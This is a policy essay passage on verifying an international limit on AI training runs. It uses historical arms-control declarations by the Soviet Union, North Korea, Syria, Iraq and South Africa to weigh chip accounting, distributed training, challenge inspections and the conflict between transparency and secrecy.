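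Soviet leaders kept lying about their biological weapons programme after it was exposed. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew that the programme existed and denied it. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports that internal documents show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up as the protests came in.

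Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme, and that September Russia promised access to its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western countries gained access to the civilian laboratories through programmes that helped convert them to peaceful work. The three main military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote, and he mentions no sanctions.

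### North Korea

North Korea had to give a much more detailed account. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but did not bring the required inspection agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late. On 4 May 1992 it sent the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of its nuclear material and facilities. It also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated this in a single operation in 1990.

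The agency had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme and was now using more sophisticated methods. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so chemists can estimate when it was separated. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, reports that the agency's analyses pointed to several rounds of separation. The waste didn't match the plutonium either. American satellite images then showed two structures missing from North Korea's list, both of a kind that usually holds nuclear waste. The North Koreans had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage.

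North Korea refused to let inspectors into the two buildings, saying they were military. On 1 April 1993, less than 11 months after the declaration, the agency's board found North Korea in breach. The board could do this without knowing whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

The UN Security Council responded by inviting North Korea to meet its obligations. After another year of obstruction, and talk of war, the United States agreed in October 1994 to arrange the supply of two modern power reactors, worth about $4 billion, and fuel oil. In return, North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its nuclear programme. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the two buildings.

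Critics complained that North Korea was being paid to stop doing something it should never have started. Fischer is more sympathetic to the deal. One of the unfinished reactors could have produced enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year, and nobody had a credible alternative. But the deal collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people at Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared its chemical stocks and 27 production facilities. The chemicals left the country in 2014 to be destroyed abroad, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has since verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

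The organisation began finding gaps in the declaration in 2014. Two years later its head complained that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible", according to Al-Bab (2025), a website about the Arab world. The best evidence of undeclared weapons came from later attacks. Flatoff (2026) notes in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that the government attacked civilians with sarin in 2017 and that a chlorine attack followed in 2018. The United States launched airstrikes each time.

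Formal penalties took longer. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that in July 2020 Syria got 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had. It completed none of the required steps. In April 2021 the other parties suspended several of its rights and privileges under the convention, but it still didn't comply.

Inspectors reached the hidden weapons only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new government helped with 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026, more than 12 years after Syria joined the convention, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. In August they verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era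 Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Even a cooperative government can't easily correct an earlier false declaration. Over 100 more locations may have been part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, and the country's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he doesn't expect a completely accurate declaration.

### What a declaration adds

These three lies were all discovered. Nobody can count the lies that were never discovered, or the states that told the truth because they feared inspectors. But even North Korea's lie, which was exposed fastest, took more than twice as long to discover as Ruritania's training run would take.

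North Korea is nevertheless the best case for requiring declarations, because its account was specific enough for a chemist to disprove. If it had declared only that its nuclear work was peaceful, the waste samples would not have contradicted it, and the board would have had to prove that North Korea was building a bomb. The gaps in its account gave inspectors a reason to demand access, and its refusal deepened their suspicion.

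The same could happen with chips. Suppose Ruritania declares 200,000 chips, but the manufacturers' records show that it bought 260,000. The missing 60,000 could do a secret training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the time the declared run takes. Arcadia could ask where the chips were, and Ruritania would be in breach if it had left them out of its declaration. Arcadia wouldn't have to find the secret run or guess what it was for.

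Detail makes lying harder because the lies have to fit together. Suppose each false detail has a 15% chance of exposing Ruritania. A lie with one such detail would probably go undetected, but with 15 the chance of detection is 1 − 0.85^15, or 91%. That figure is optimistic because it treats the details as independent. A competent ministry would invent one consistent story and make its chip records, electricity bills and staff lists agree with it.

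A vague declaration has none of these advantages. Ruritania's announcement that its model is for medicine and science is more like the Soviet promise than North Korea's plutonium figure. A duty to justify training therefore helps against liars only if the reasons include facts that someone outside the country can check.

False declarations can also be partly true. Assad's government lied about its chemical weapons, but it gave up many of them. The danger is that people will assume such a declaration is complete. The OPCW certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, but some people on social media took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left, as Al-Bab recounts.

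Without a duty to declare, Ruritania would be no easier to catch. Its neighbours would still need satellites, spies and defectors to find a secret data centre, and when they found one, it would break no rule. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly reply that this misses their point that the duty would constrain Arcadia but not Ruritania.

An agreement could reduce that loss. Under a duty to provide evidence, Arcadia could start training as soon as it handed over its files, losing very little time. Under a duty to wait, Arcadia could have the right to stop waiting as soon as Ruritania blocked an inspection. But that right would help only after someone had grounds to request an inspection, and if Ruritania's lie lasted as long as the Soviet one, Arcadia could wait 14 years for nothing.

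### What open states would gain

Supporters also argue that open states have less to lose from disclosure, since others watch them anyway. American developers have published detailed accounts of their models' break-ins, and some have made voluntary commitments to the White House. The Chinese government can read all of this for free. If both countries had to declare large sites and training runs, Beijing would probably learn less about America than Washington would learn about China.

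Dodge and Hochberg think the exchange would instead favour unscrupulous governments, which they say learned more about the weapons in question from past treaties than they revealed. Which side gains probably depends on what the parties must disclose. Arcadia's newspapers may already have printed the location of its data centres, but not its training code. If the two sides had to exchange code, Arcadia would give away something valuable and might get a fake in return.

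The argument also relies on a sharper distinction between open and closed states than exists. Chinese developers publish the parameters of many of their models, so anyone can download and test them, which is impossible with most leading American models. However, outsiders learn nothing from this about the models that a closed state keeps to itself.

Open states sometimes deceive too. The United States announced the end of its biological weapons programme in November 1969. Leitenberg describes how the FBI and the US Army then used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was continuing in secret. The CIA and the president's National Security Council found out only in early 1971. Leitenberg doesn't think this affected the Soviet decision to break the convention, but cases like this might give a closed state reason to doubt an open one.

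### When exposure costs nothing

The replies all depend on states suffering when they are caught declaring falsely. In the three historical cases, the consequences were surprisingly mild. The Soviet Union faced protests. North Korea lost some technical assistance and was then promised two reactors. Syria lost privileges in an organisation it was already deceiving, and the American airstrikes were a response to its use of chemical weapons, not to its false declarations.

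With *L* near zero, better inspections would hardly have changed the calculation. Dodge and Hochberg make the same point about the Treaty of Versailles. The other parties knew that Germany was violating it and did nothing that would make Germany stop. This is their most convincing example, though it has little to do with false declarations, since the problem was the victors' lack of will to act.

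*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a breach but can't punish one. It has to refer the matter to the Security Council, where China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for frontier training, can each veto sanctions against themselves. An AI agency would probably have the same weakness.

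Other states would have to impose the penalty themselves, most obviously by cutting off the supply of chips. Belfield's plan already bars countries outside the system from buying the most advanced ones. Suppose that Ruritania would lose three times as much from being cut off as it could gain from a secret model. It would then expect to lose by lying once the chance of detection passed a third, even if it kept the model. Inspectors might reach that detection rate, though not necessarily within five months.

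Dodge and Hochberg want to withhold the chips whatever China declares. That would slow China down, if smugglers didn't undo it, but the threat of withholding chips could then no longer deter false declarations, because a state that can't buy them either way has nothing to lose by lying. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that control over the supply will last only another five to ten years, so an agreement that relies on this penalty would have to start well before then.

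Vaynman and Volpe suggest avoiding the problem by regulating what states do instead of what they have. For example, Ruritania would promise never to use AI against Arcadia's power grid, and nobody would need to inspect a training run or believe a declaration. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states could respond only after the damage was done. Arcadia would also have to work out who had attacked it and find a penalty that mattered more to Ruritania than being caught in a lie had.

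## Whether the duty demands proof of a negative

A duty of justification could require a state to explain a training run it has declared, or to show that it isn't carrying out any others. The objection that the duty asks a state to prove a negative, which supposedly nobody can do, conflates these two demands.

To explain the declared run, Ruritania mostly has to support positive claims. The run has a place, a start date, code, data and a budget, and Ruritania holds all the records. Inspectors can check its account against the actual run, for instance by re-running parts of the training. Some of Ruritania's claims about the model will still be negative, such as a claim that it can't hack. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may struggle to produce credible evidence that it lacks one. Even for these claims, the reviewers have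 a particular model to test.

To show that it has no other training run, Ruritania would have to account for every building in the country. A convincing account of what one team of engineers does would not show that no other team exists. Even if Ruritania published strict laws and pointed to companies it had punished, its neighbours would still wonder whether the government was secretly breaking those laws itself.

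People often prove negatives. Anyone can prove there is no elephant in a kitchen by looking. The task gets harder as the place gets bigger and the thing gets smaller, and 320 AI chips are small enough to fit into about 40 servers.

Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors deal with the problem of proving a negative. They start from what the state has declared, because a list of sites contains a limited number of specific claims. They also look for omissions and inconsistencies, which makes it riskier for the state to leave things out. Finally, they count a resource that a secret project would need and that exists in a known quantity, such as chip-hours.

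### How many chips can go missing

Suppose Arcadia declares 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second, which is about the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume they manage 40% of that speed. After 90 days, inspectors have accounted for 98,000 chips and don't know what the other 2,000 were doing. Those 2,000 chips could have performed:

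2,000 × (0.4 × 10^15) × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is six times the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. To be sure that Arcadia had stayed under the limit, the inspectors could leave no more than about 320 chips, or 0.3% of the total, unexplained. The table gives the corresponding figures for higher limits and for a longer secret run.

| Size of the forbidden run | Missing chips needed to do it in 90 days | Missing chips needed to do it in a year |
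| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's limit) | 320 (0.3%) | 80 (0.08%) |
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) | 3,200 (3%) | 800 (0.8%) |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) | 32,000 (32%) | 7,900 (8%) |

Whether a state can rule out a breach depends on how many chips are missing, not on their share of the total. A state with a million chips would have to account for 99.97% of them, or all but about 300, to rule out a 90-day breach of MIRI's limit.

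The sum assumes the worst case for the missing chips, in which all of them spent the whole 90 days on one secret run and worked as efficiently as chips in an ordinary data centre. In reality some would be broken, stolen or still in their boxes. But the sum also assumes, in Arcadia's favour, that the inspectors are right about the other 98,000 chips, that none of the missing chips is faster than Arcadia said, and that Arcadia had only 100,000 chips to begin with.

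An honest state could easily fail this test. Suppose 1% of Arcadia's chips break each year and technicians throw them away without recording it. Arcadia would lose track of 320 chips in about four months, even if it trained nothing in secret. If Arcadia bore the burden of persuasion, careless record-keeping alone could put it in breach.

Scher and Thiergart suggest finding all the chips at one point in time and then monitoring them. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Later, chips could be located remotely. Each chip would answer messages from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would put an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server. This would need better security than today's chips probably have, because anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies a chip could make it appear to be somewhere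 else.

### Chips outside the count

Inspectors could account for all 100,000 chips that Arcadia declared, find no discrepancy, and still miss 10,000 that it had smuggled in. The smuggled chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is 30 times MIRI's limit.

The starting total therefore has to come from someone other than Arcadia. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and hidden sites may be hard to spot. But manufacturers' sales records are no help if middlemen can resell the chips unnoticed, so the method depends on preventing smuggling.

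A state might also make chips in secret. Harack and colleagues reply that money and engineers are limited, so the more a country puts into its declared factories, the less it has left for hidden ones. Outsiders could use this to estimate roughly how many chips they might be missing. That estimate might be precise enough for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but it can't rule out 320 hidden chips.

Training spread over many sites could also be harder to detect and shut down. Chips that train a model together normally exchange huge amounts of data, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Newer methods need much less communication. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two forms of it, training across several clusters and training on computers contributed by a community's members.

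*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between sites, but it also cites a judgement that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. The paper warns that if they do, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs. It also takes seriously Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over all distributed computing, which is at best unrealistic.

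Scher and Thiergart proposed slowing the connections between groups of declared chips, so that a model could still send out its answers but the chips couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. This looked promising in 2024, but less so if training needs only a hundredth of the bandwidth.

MIRI found a gap of this kind in its own draft, which requires states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the draft already treated chips working together over a network as one cluster, so a training run spread across small unregistered sites was forbidden. But if inspectors had found one of those sites, its owner could have denied that it was part of a larger cluster, and the inspectors would have had to prove that it was.

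A MIRI researcher simulated such networks by extrapolating from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. MIRI then added a second test, which also requires a cluster to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory combined, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that with this test, secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips costs nearly twice as much and requires five times as many sites.

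It also argues that a network of this kind would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that some of them would surely reveal it. This is persuasive for very large runs, since performing 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s, or 20,000 sites with 16 chips each. But a run just over the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 20 such sites if scattering the chips didn't reduce their efficiency, and perhaps 40 if it halved their output. A government could probably find a few loyal technicians to maintain that many sites.

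So the accounting could give Ruritania's neighbours reasonable confidence that it had no second run of 10^27 FLOP, but much less confidence that it had never exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Another MIRI paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), warns that developers may arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq had to account for weapons that it no longer possessed. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) gave it fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons material and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had to give up all of these and let inspectors in. Other countries could not import Iraqi goods until the council agreed that Iraq had done everything required.

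This gave Iraq both burdens of proof. The sanctions stayed if the evidence was inconclusive, and any of the council's five permanent members could veto a decision that Iraq had complied.

Iraq hid some of its weapons and then secretly destroyed many of them in 1991, with no inspectors present. Part of its later explanation was false. According to UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq until 1998, Iraq claimed that 15 special missile warheads had arrived at Nibai on the night of 8 July 1991 and that it had destroyed them there the next day. Aerial photographs from that day showed no warheads and no destruction. Other Iraqi accounts turned out to be correct, so the inspectors couldn't dismiss everything Iraq told them.

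UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002) gave Iraq 30 days to produce a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". The declaration had to cover even the chemical, biological and nuclear work that Iraq said was peaceful. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice and interview anyone in private. False statements or omissions, combined with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach.

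Iraq submitted about 12,000 pages, but Hans Blix, the head of the new inspection commission, told the council that most were reprints of earlier documents. Inspectors had much better access than before, and by 8 January 2003 they had carried out 150 inspections at 127 sites without finding a "smoking gun". Blix warned in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) that weapons could still be at other sites, underground or in mobile units. If Iraq had hidden a single store of weapons in one of 10,000 buildings, random visits to 127 of them would have had about a 1.3% chance of finding it, though good intelligence would have improved the odds.

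Iraqi officials thought they should have the benefit of the doubt. Blix answered that a court may acquit a person accused of possessing illegal weapons for lack of evidence, but a state that had used such weapons needed to present solid evidence that they were gone. As evidence, he suggested budgets, letters of credit, production and destruction records, transport notes and interviews with people who had not been intimidated. Without such evidence, he said, inspectors couldn't close a file on the ground that "Iraq cannot prove the negative".

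Blix asked for positive facts that would make the negative more believable. For example, he wanted the names of everyone who had worked on the weapons programmes, because their having ordinary jobs now would support Iraq's claim. Iraq named 393 people but left out some whom it had listed in earlier declarations. If its neighbours suspected a secret training run, Ruritania could offer the same kind of evidence by showing where its best AI engineers work and what they have been doing.

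The best-known gap was in Iraq's count of the chemical bombs it had used during its war with Iran. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 between 1983 and 1988, but an air force document put the number at 13,000. Blix said in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* (2003) that the missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and that inspectors had to treat them as unaccounted for.

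Iraq became more helpful over the following weeks. A United Nations (2003) press release from 7 March reports that Blix told the council Iraqi initiatives had accelerated since the end of January. Iraq had accepted that it must destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which had flown as far as 183 kilometres in tests. Some council members wanted to give the inspectors more time. Inspections ended on 18 March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*, and an American-led coalition invaded that month.

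The coalition's Iraq Survey Group (ISG) then searched the country. It found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions but no stockpile. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production. Iraq had broken the rules on missiles, but its central claim about chemical weapons was apparently true, and it had been unable to prove it.

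### What a failed account is worth as evidence

Before the Iraq War, American analysts largely assumed that Iraq still had banned weapons, partly because it had cooperated so badly with inspectors. Their suspicion was reasonable, but a state's failure to account for something is strong evidence of cheating only if honest states rarely fail in the same way.

Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that Ruritania is hiding a training run, and that a state hiding one fails the chip audit 95% of the time. If record-keeping is so poor that honest states fail 60% of the time, Ruritania's failure raises the inspectors' estimate only from 20% to 28%. If honest states fail just 5% of the time, the same failure raises it to 83%.

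An agreement should therefore require good records from the start, before anyone suspects anything. Keeping serial numbers, repair logs and certificates for destroyed chips would be tedious but cheap. Iraq had to reconstruct what had happened to its weapons years afterwards, and it said it no longer had the documents.

### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa had also destroyed its weapons with no inspectors present, but it later satisfied them. It had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency an inventory of its nuclear material, but it didn't disclose the weapons programme until March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk revealed it. His government then invited inspectors to visit any site they wanted. They compared the enrichment plant's operating records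 with the country's remaining uranium and talked to people who had worked on the bombs. Later that year, the agency reported no sign that anything was missing or that the programme had survived.

RFE/RL (2003), an American-funded broadcaster, reported that Blix, who had run the agency at the time, kept recommending South Africa's example to Iraq. South Africa's evidence was imperfect because it had destroyed many of its weapons design documents, but it had kept enough of the most important records, those on how much enriched uranium it had made.

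Uranium is also easier to account for than germs. Enriching it takes a large plant, and inspectors can compare the amount produced with what remains. Iraq's 2002 declaration left out some 650 kilograms of bacterial growth medium, enough by Blix's calculation to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Inspectors had made more progress on Iraq's nuclear weapons programme than on its biological one. By 2003, the agency had destroyed the main nuclear facilities and removed the material that could go into a bomb.

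A state might convince its neighbours that it has no large group of undeclared chips, because chips are expensive, come from a few factories and, like uranium, don't multiply. It would find it much harder to convince them that it has no copy of a forbidden model on a hard drive somewhere, because anyone who has the file can copy it, much as anthrax can be grown from a small sample.

In the last months before the war, Iraq gave inspectors access that was not obviously worse than South Africa's. Blix said that Iraq had let his teams into every site they asked to see, and promptly in all but one case. But this came after years of obstruction, and Iraq offered little evidence to go with the access. Inspectors in South Africa could check what they saw against documents and what people told them.

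The two governments also wanted different things. South Africa had decided for itself to give up its weapons and welcomed inspections as a way to convince others that it had. Saddam Hussein wanted to end the sanctions, but he also wanted to look strong to his enemies and keep the expertise to rebuild his weapons. The ISG's *Regime Strategic Intent* names Iran as his main reason for wanting such weapons. Complete proof that Iraq had disarmed would have reassured Washington, but it would also have shown Iran that Iraq no longer had them. A government with a weak AI programme might have a similar reason to keep its rivals uncertain about its capabilities.

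Finally, the inspectors had different mandates. In South Africa they had to check one kind of material under an ordinary safeguards agreement, and if doubt remained they could continue inspecting. In Iraq they had to settle questions about four kinds of weapons for a council that had imposed sanctions and threatened "serious consequences". No inspector could have removed every doubt about Iraq, and people could use any that remained to argue for sanctions or war. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by making further inspections the normal response to an unexplained gap and reserving severe penalties for a refusal to cooperate or evidence of a secret training run.

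### A duty that begins with a challenge

The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a middle course between presuming innocence and requiring every state to prove it. Members routinely declare certain chemicals and factories, and inspectors visit many of the sites. Members don't have to prove that they have none elsewhere. But under Article IX, any member can demand an inspection of a particular place in another member's territory. The challenger has to say what raised its concern, and the convention's executive council can stop an abusive request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The challenged state then has to make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance".

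The negative a state must prove is much smaller if its accuser first has to produce evidence. Suppose Arcadia's satellites show that a furniture warehouse in Ruritania gives off as much heat as a small data centre. Arcadia would carry the initial burden of production, and the satellite evidence would probably meet it. Ruritania would then have to show that this warehouse, rather than the whole country, contains no undeclared chips, which it could do by opening the building to inspection.

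The convention also requires an effort rather than a result. A state that has honestly lost some of its records can meet the duty by opening the site, producing the records it has and letting its staff answer questions. Iraq could not meet its duty this way under Resolution 687, because the sanctions would end only when the council agreed that Iraq had done everything required.

The weakness is that a state has to make the challenge, and none appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members didn't request one even in Syria, whose declaration inspectors had doubted for years. A challenge amounts to a public accusation, and a government that makes one risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, or a challenge to its own sites in return. It may also have to reveal its intelligence. The power to challenge may still have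 discouraged some cheating, but nobody can measure that.

MIRI's draft would let the United States and China inspect at random as well as on suspicion. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles similarly gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections at declared sites. For AI, a quota could also cover undeclared buildings. If Arcadia had ten visits a year and always used them all, it could ask to see the furniture warehouse without accusing Ruritania of anything.

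## Whether a state can justify a run without giving away secrets

Arcadia's inspectors might find only furniture in Ruritania's furniture warehouse and still learn where the security cameras point. They would learn much more at the declared data centre, and most from the file in which Ruritania justifies its training run.

| What a convincing file would contain | Why reviewers would want it | Who could exploit it |
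| --- | --- | --- |
| Training code | To check what the run will do | Rival developers, who could reuse it |
| Training methods | To judge how capable and controllable the model will be | Rival developers, who could match the model with fewer chips |
| Training data | To look for dangerous material, such as virology papers | Competitors, and anyone who wants the private records in it |
| Model weights (the trained parameters), once they exist | To test the model | Anyone with enough chips to run it |
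| Military uses | To check the stated purpose | Enemy armed forces, which could prepare for them |
| Location of the chips | To count them | Hackers, saboteurs and planners of air strikes |

The weights are probably the most valuable item. At two bytes per parameter, Ruritania's 2 trillion parameters take up 4 terabytes, which fit on one hard drive. A thief who copied them would have a model that cost about $1.4 billion in chip time to train.

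### Why arms control is rare

States keep arming even when a deal to limit weapons would save both sides money. Each side fears the other will cheat, and a state could end that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) think states refuse because inspectors would also see things that could help an enemy.

For a deal to work, inspectors must therefore see enough to catch cheating quickly, but they must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If they cannot catch cheating quickly without learning that much, no deal is possible.

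Suppose each visit to a Ruritanian site has a 15% chance of uncovering a secret training run. Arcadia wants to be 85% sure of finding one, so it needs 12 visits. Each visit also has a 5% chance of exposing a weakness that Arcadia could exploit. Ruritania won't accept a total risk above 35%, so it can allow only eight visits, and the talks fail.

Ruritania might then offer to cover its most sensitive equipment. If this cuts the risk of exposure to 2% a visit, Ruritania can allow 21 visits, and any number from 12 to 21 satisfies both sides. But if the covers also reduce the chance of finding a secret run to 8% a visit, Arcadia needs 23 visits and the talks fail again. Protecting secrets this way can help only if it reduces the risk of exposure by a larger proportion than it reduces the chance of detecting cheating.

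Coe and Vaynman say the conflict between inspection and secrecy is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick or easily mistaken for a civilian one, because inspectors then have to look more closely. It is also worse when the site holds other secrets. A ban on producing material for nuclear bombs requires visits to a few large plants, while a ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases. A limit on the size of training runs is more like the ban on producing material, and a rule against military uses is more like the ban on making bombs.

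Their historical cases fit this fairly well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it couldn't otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful limits of the period covered large warships, which governments could count with the help of spies. Most agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union also covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

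The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better-protected secrets would have prevented.

### When the evidence is also the recipe

The conflict between openness and security is worse for AI than for most of the weapons Coe and Vaynman discuss, because inspectors who understand a training method can take it home with them, which they can't do with a missile they have seen.

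To persuade Arcadia that its model will be safe, Ruritania has to explain why its methods work to reviewers who are expert enough to spot a mistake. Those reviewers are also expert enough to use the methods themselves. If Ruritania kept the file vague, they would ask the same questions about the gaps that a rival's engineers would ask.

If Ruritania's file contained a year's worth of improvements that Arcadia lacked, and these cut the computation needed by the usual two-thirds, an Arcadian company could match the 200,000-chip run with about 67,000 chips. The company would also save research time. If Ruritania's engineers had tried 50 ideas and found three that worked, the company could skip the 47 that failed.

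States can sometimes protect a secret by waiting to disclose it until it is out of date. Harack and colleagues list the delay between an activity and its verification as one of the terms governments could negotiate. But a state required to justify a run before training would have to do so when its methods are newest and most valuable.

A duty to justify training runs could also make the world more dangerous. If the reviewing body passed each country's best methods to all the others, every government could build a more capable model sooner. If it kept the files to itself, a spy could steal every member's secrets by breaking into a single archive.

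This is a very strong objection to handing over methods, but a weaker one to handing over other parts of the file, because Ruritania can prove how many chips it has without revealing what its engineers have discovered.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

A similar objection helped defeat a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention's parties began negotiating a protocol in 1995 and had a 218-page draft by 2001. Under it, states would declare the laboratories and factories most relevant to the convention, and international teams would visit some of them at random. On 25 July 2001, the United States said it couldn't support the draft, even with changes.

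Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, gave the reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The commercial reason was that a biotechnology plant has many kinds of secrets. Its total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and its efficiency may come from how its equipment is arranged. A company would have to hide a great deal from visitors, and still couldn't be sure they hadn't inferred something from what they saw. Hiding things might also look suspicious, and a competitor or a hostile government could then make accusations that the company could refute only by harming its business.

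The military reason concerned research on defences against germ weapons. The United States had the most extensive programme any participant had described, so it thought it had the most to lose. If states declared only some of this work, a cheating state could hide weapons research in places it was allowed to leave out, but Mahley said that declaring all of it would make the risk to national security information "truly unbearable".

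He also argued that inspections wouldn't work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible wouldn't give an accurate picture. If they were right, the protocol would have been nearly useless even to a country with no secrets.

Critics thought the danger to secrets was tiny. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, pointed out that no country would receive more than seven random visits a year, each by at most four people for at most two days, while the American Food and Drug Administration alone made about 22,000 inspections a year. Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, counted 12 trial visits that other countries had reported, and those countries concluded from every one that companies and laboratories could protect confidential information.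 The draft also banned sampling on ordinary visits and let the host control where visitors went.

The critics' most awkward evidence was Mahley's own statement to Congress in September 2000 that inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention had not sacrificed sensitive information. He was confident that the United States could protect its biological secrets equally well by the time any protocol was in place.

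The trial visits are weaker evidence than they look, because the visitors were presumably not trying to steal anything. The visits were also safe partly because the visitors saw so little. Rosenberg says the protocol was meant only to raise or remove suspicions, so that governments would know where to look harder, and never to find a "smoking gun". Random visits would probably expose few secrets, as the critics said, and catch few cheats, as Mahley said.

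The Institute for Policy Studies' *A Costly US Mistake on Germ Weapons* suggests a less flattering motive. The chief American negotiator had admitted to Congress that some government agencies did biological work that could "raise ambiguities" about its purpose. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, because a Ruritanian laboratory that teaches models to hack in order to build defenses would look a lot like one preparing an attack. An honest government might want to keep inspectors out of either one.

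Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, cite an official close to the talks who said the United States was the only country there that didn't support the draft. The negotiators then failed to agree even on a report of their work, because they couldn't decide whether to blame the United States. The protocol might have failed anyway, since China, Iran, Pakistan and others had significant objections of their own, according to Rosenberg.

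Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for closed states, because an open state has fewer secrets left to expose. But in this case an open state, the United States, refused inspections. It had more drug factories and defence laboratories than any other country, and its free press hadn't exposed what was inside them. It might be in the same position with AI, since its companies have many of the methods others would like to copy.

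But large training runs are easier to find than germs. Mahley accepted that inspections could work for chemical weapons, because companies make the key ingredients in a limited number of recognisable plants. A site with 200,000 chips is much more like one of those plants than a biology laboratory.

### How managed access works

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles secrets through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that shield information unrelated to compliance. The rules for challenge inspections are in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. If an AI treaty copied them and Arcadia challenged the furniture warehouse, the inspection would go roughly like this:

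1. Ruritania learns which building the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they land.
2. Within 12 hours of their landing, Ruritania starts recording every vehicle that leaves. Once the inspectors reach the site, they watch the exits themselves and may examine departing vehicles, but not people or private cars.
3. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see. Ruritania may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms instead of seeing them all.
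4. For anything it hides, Ruritania must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the thing is innocent. It could lift part of a cover, for instance, or let an inspector look in from the doorway.
5. The inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of landing, or four and a half days.

The fourth step is useful because it requires Ruritania to do more than call something secret. Random selection also works better than one might expect. If five of the warehouse's 50 rooms contained chips, inspectors who chose ten rooms at random would have a 69% chance of finding some.

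Managed access would be less useful for finding out what the chips had been doing. A logged-off computer looks the same whatever it was used for. Ruritania could erase a lot of files in four and a half days, and an engineer could carry the model past the inspectors on a small drive.

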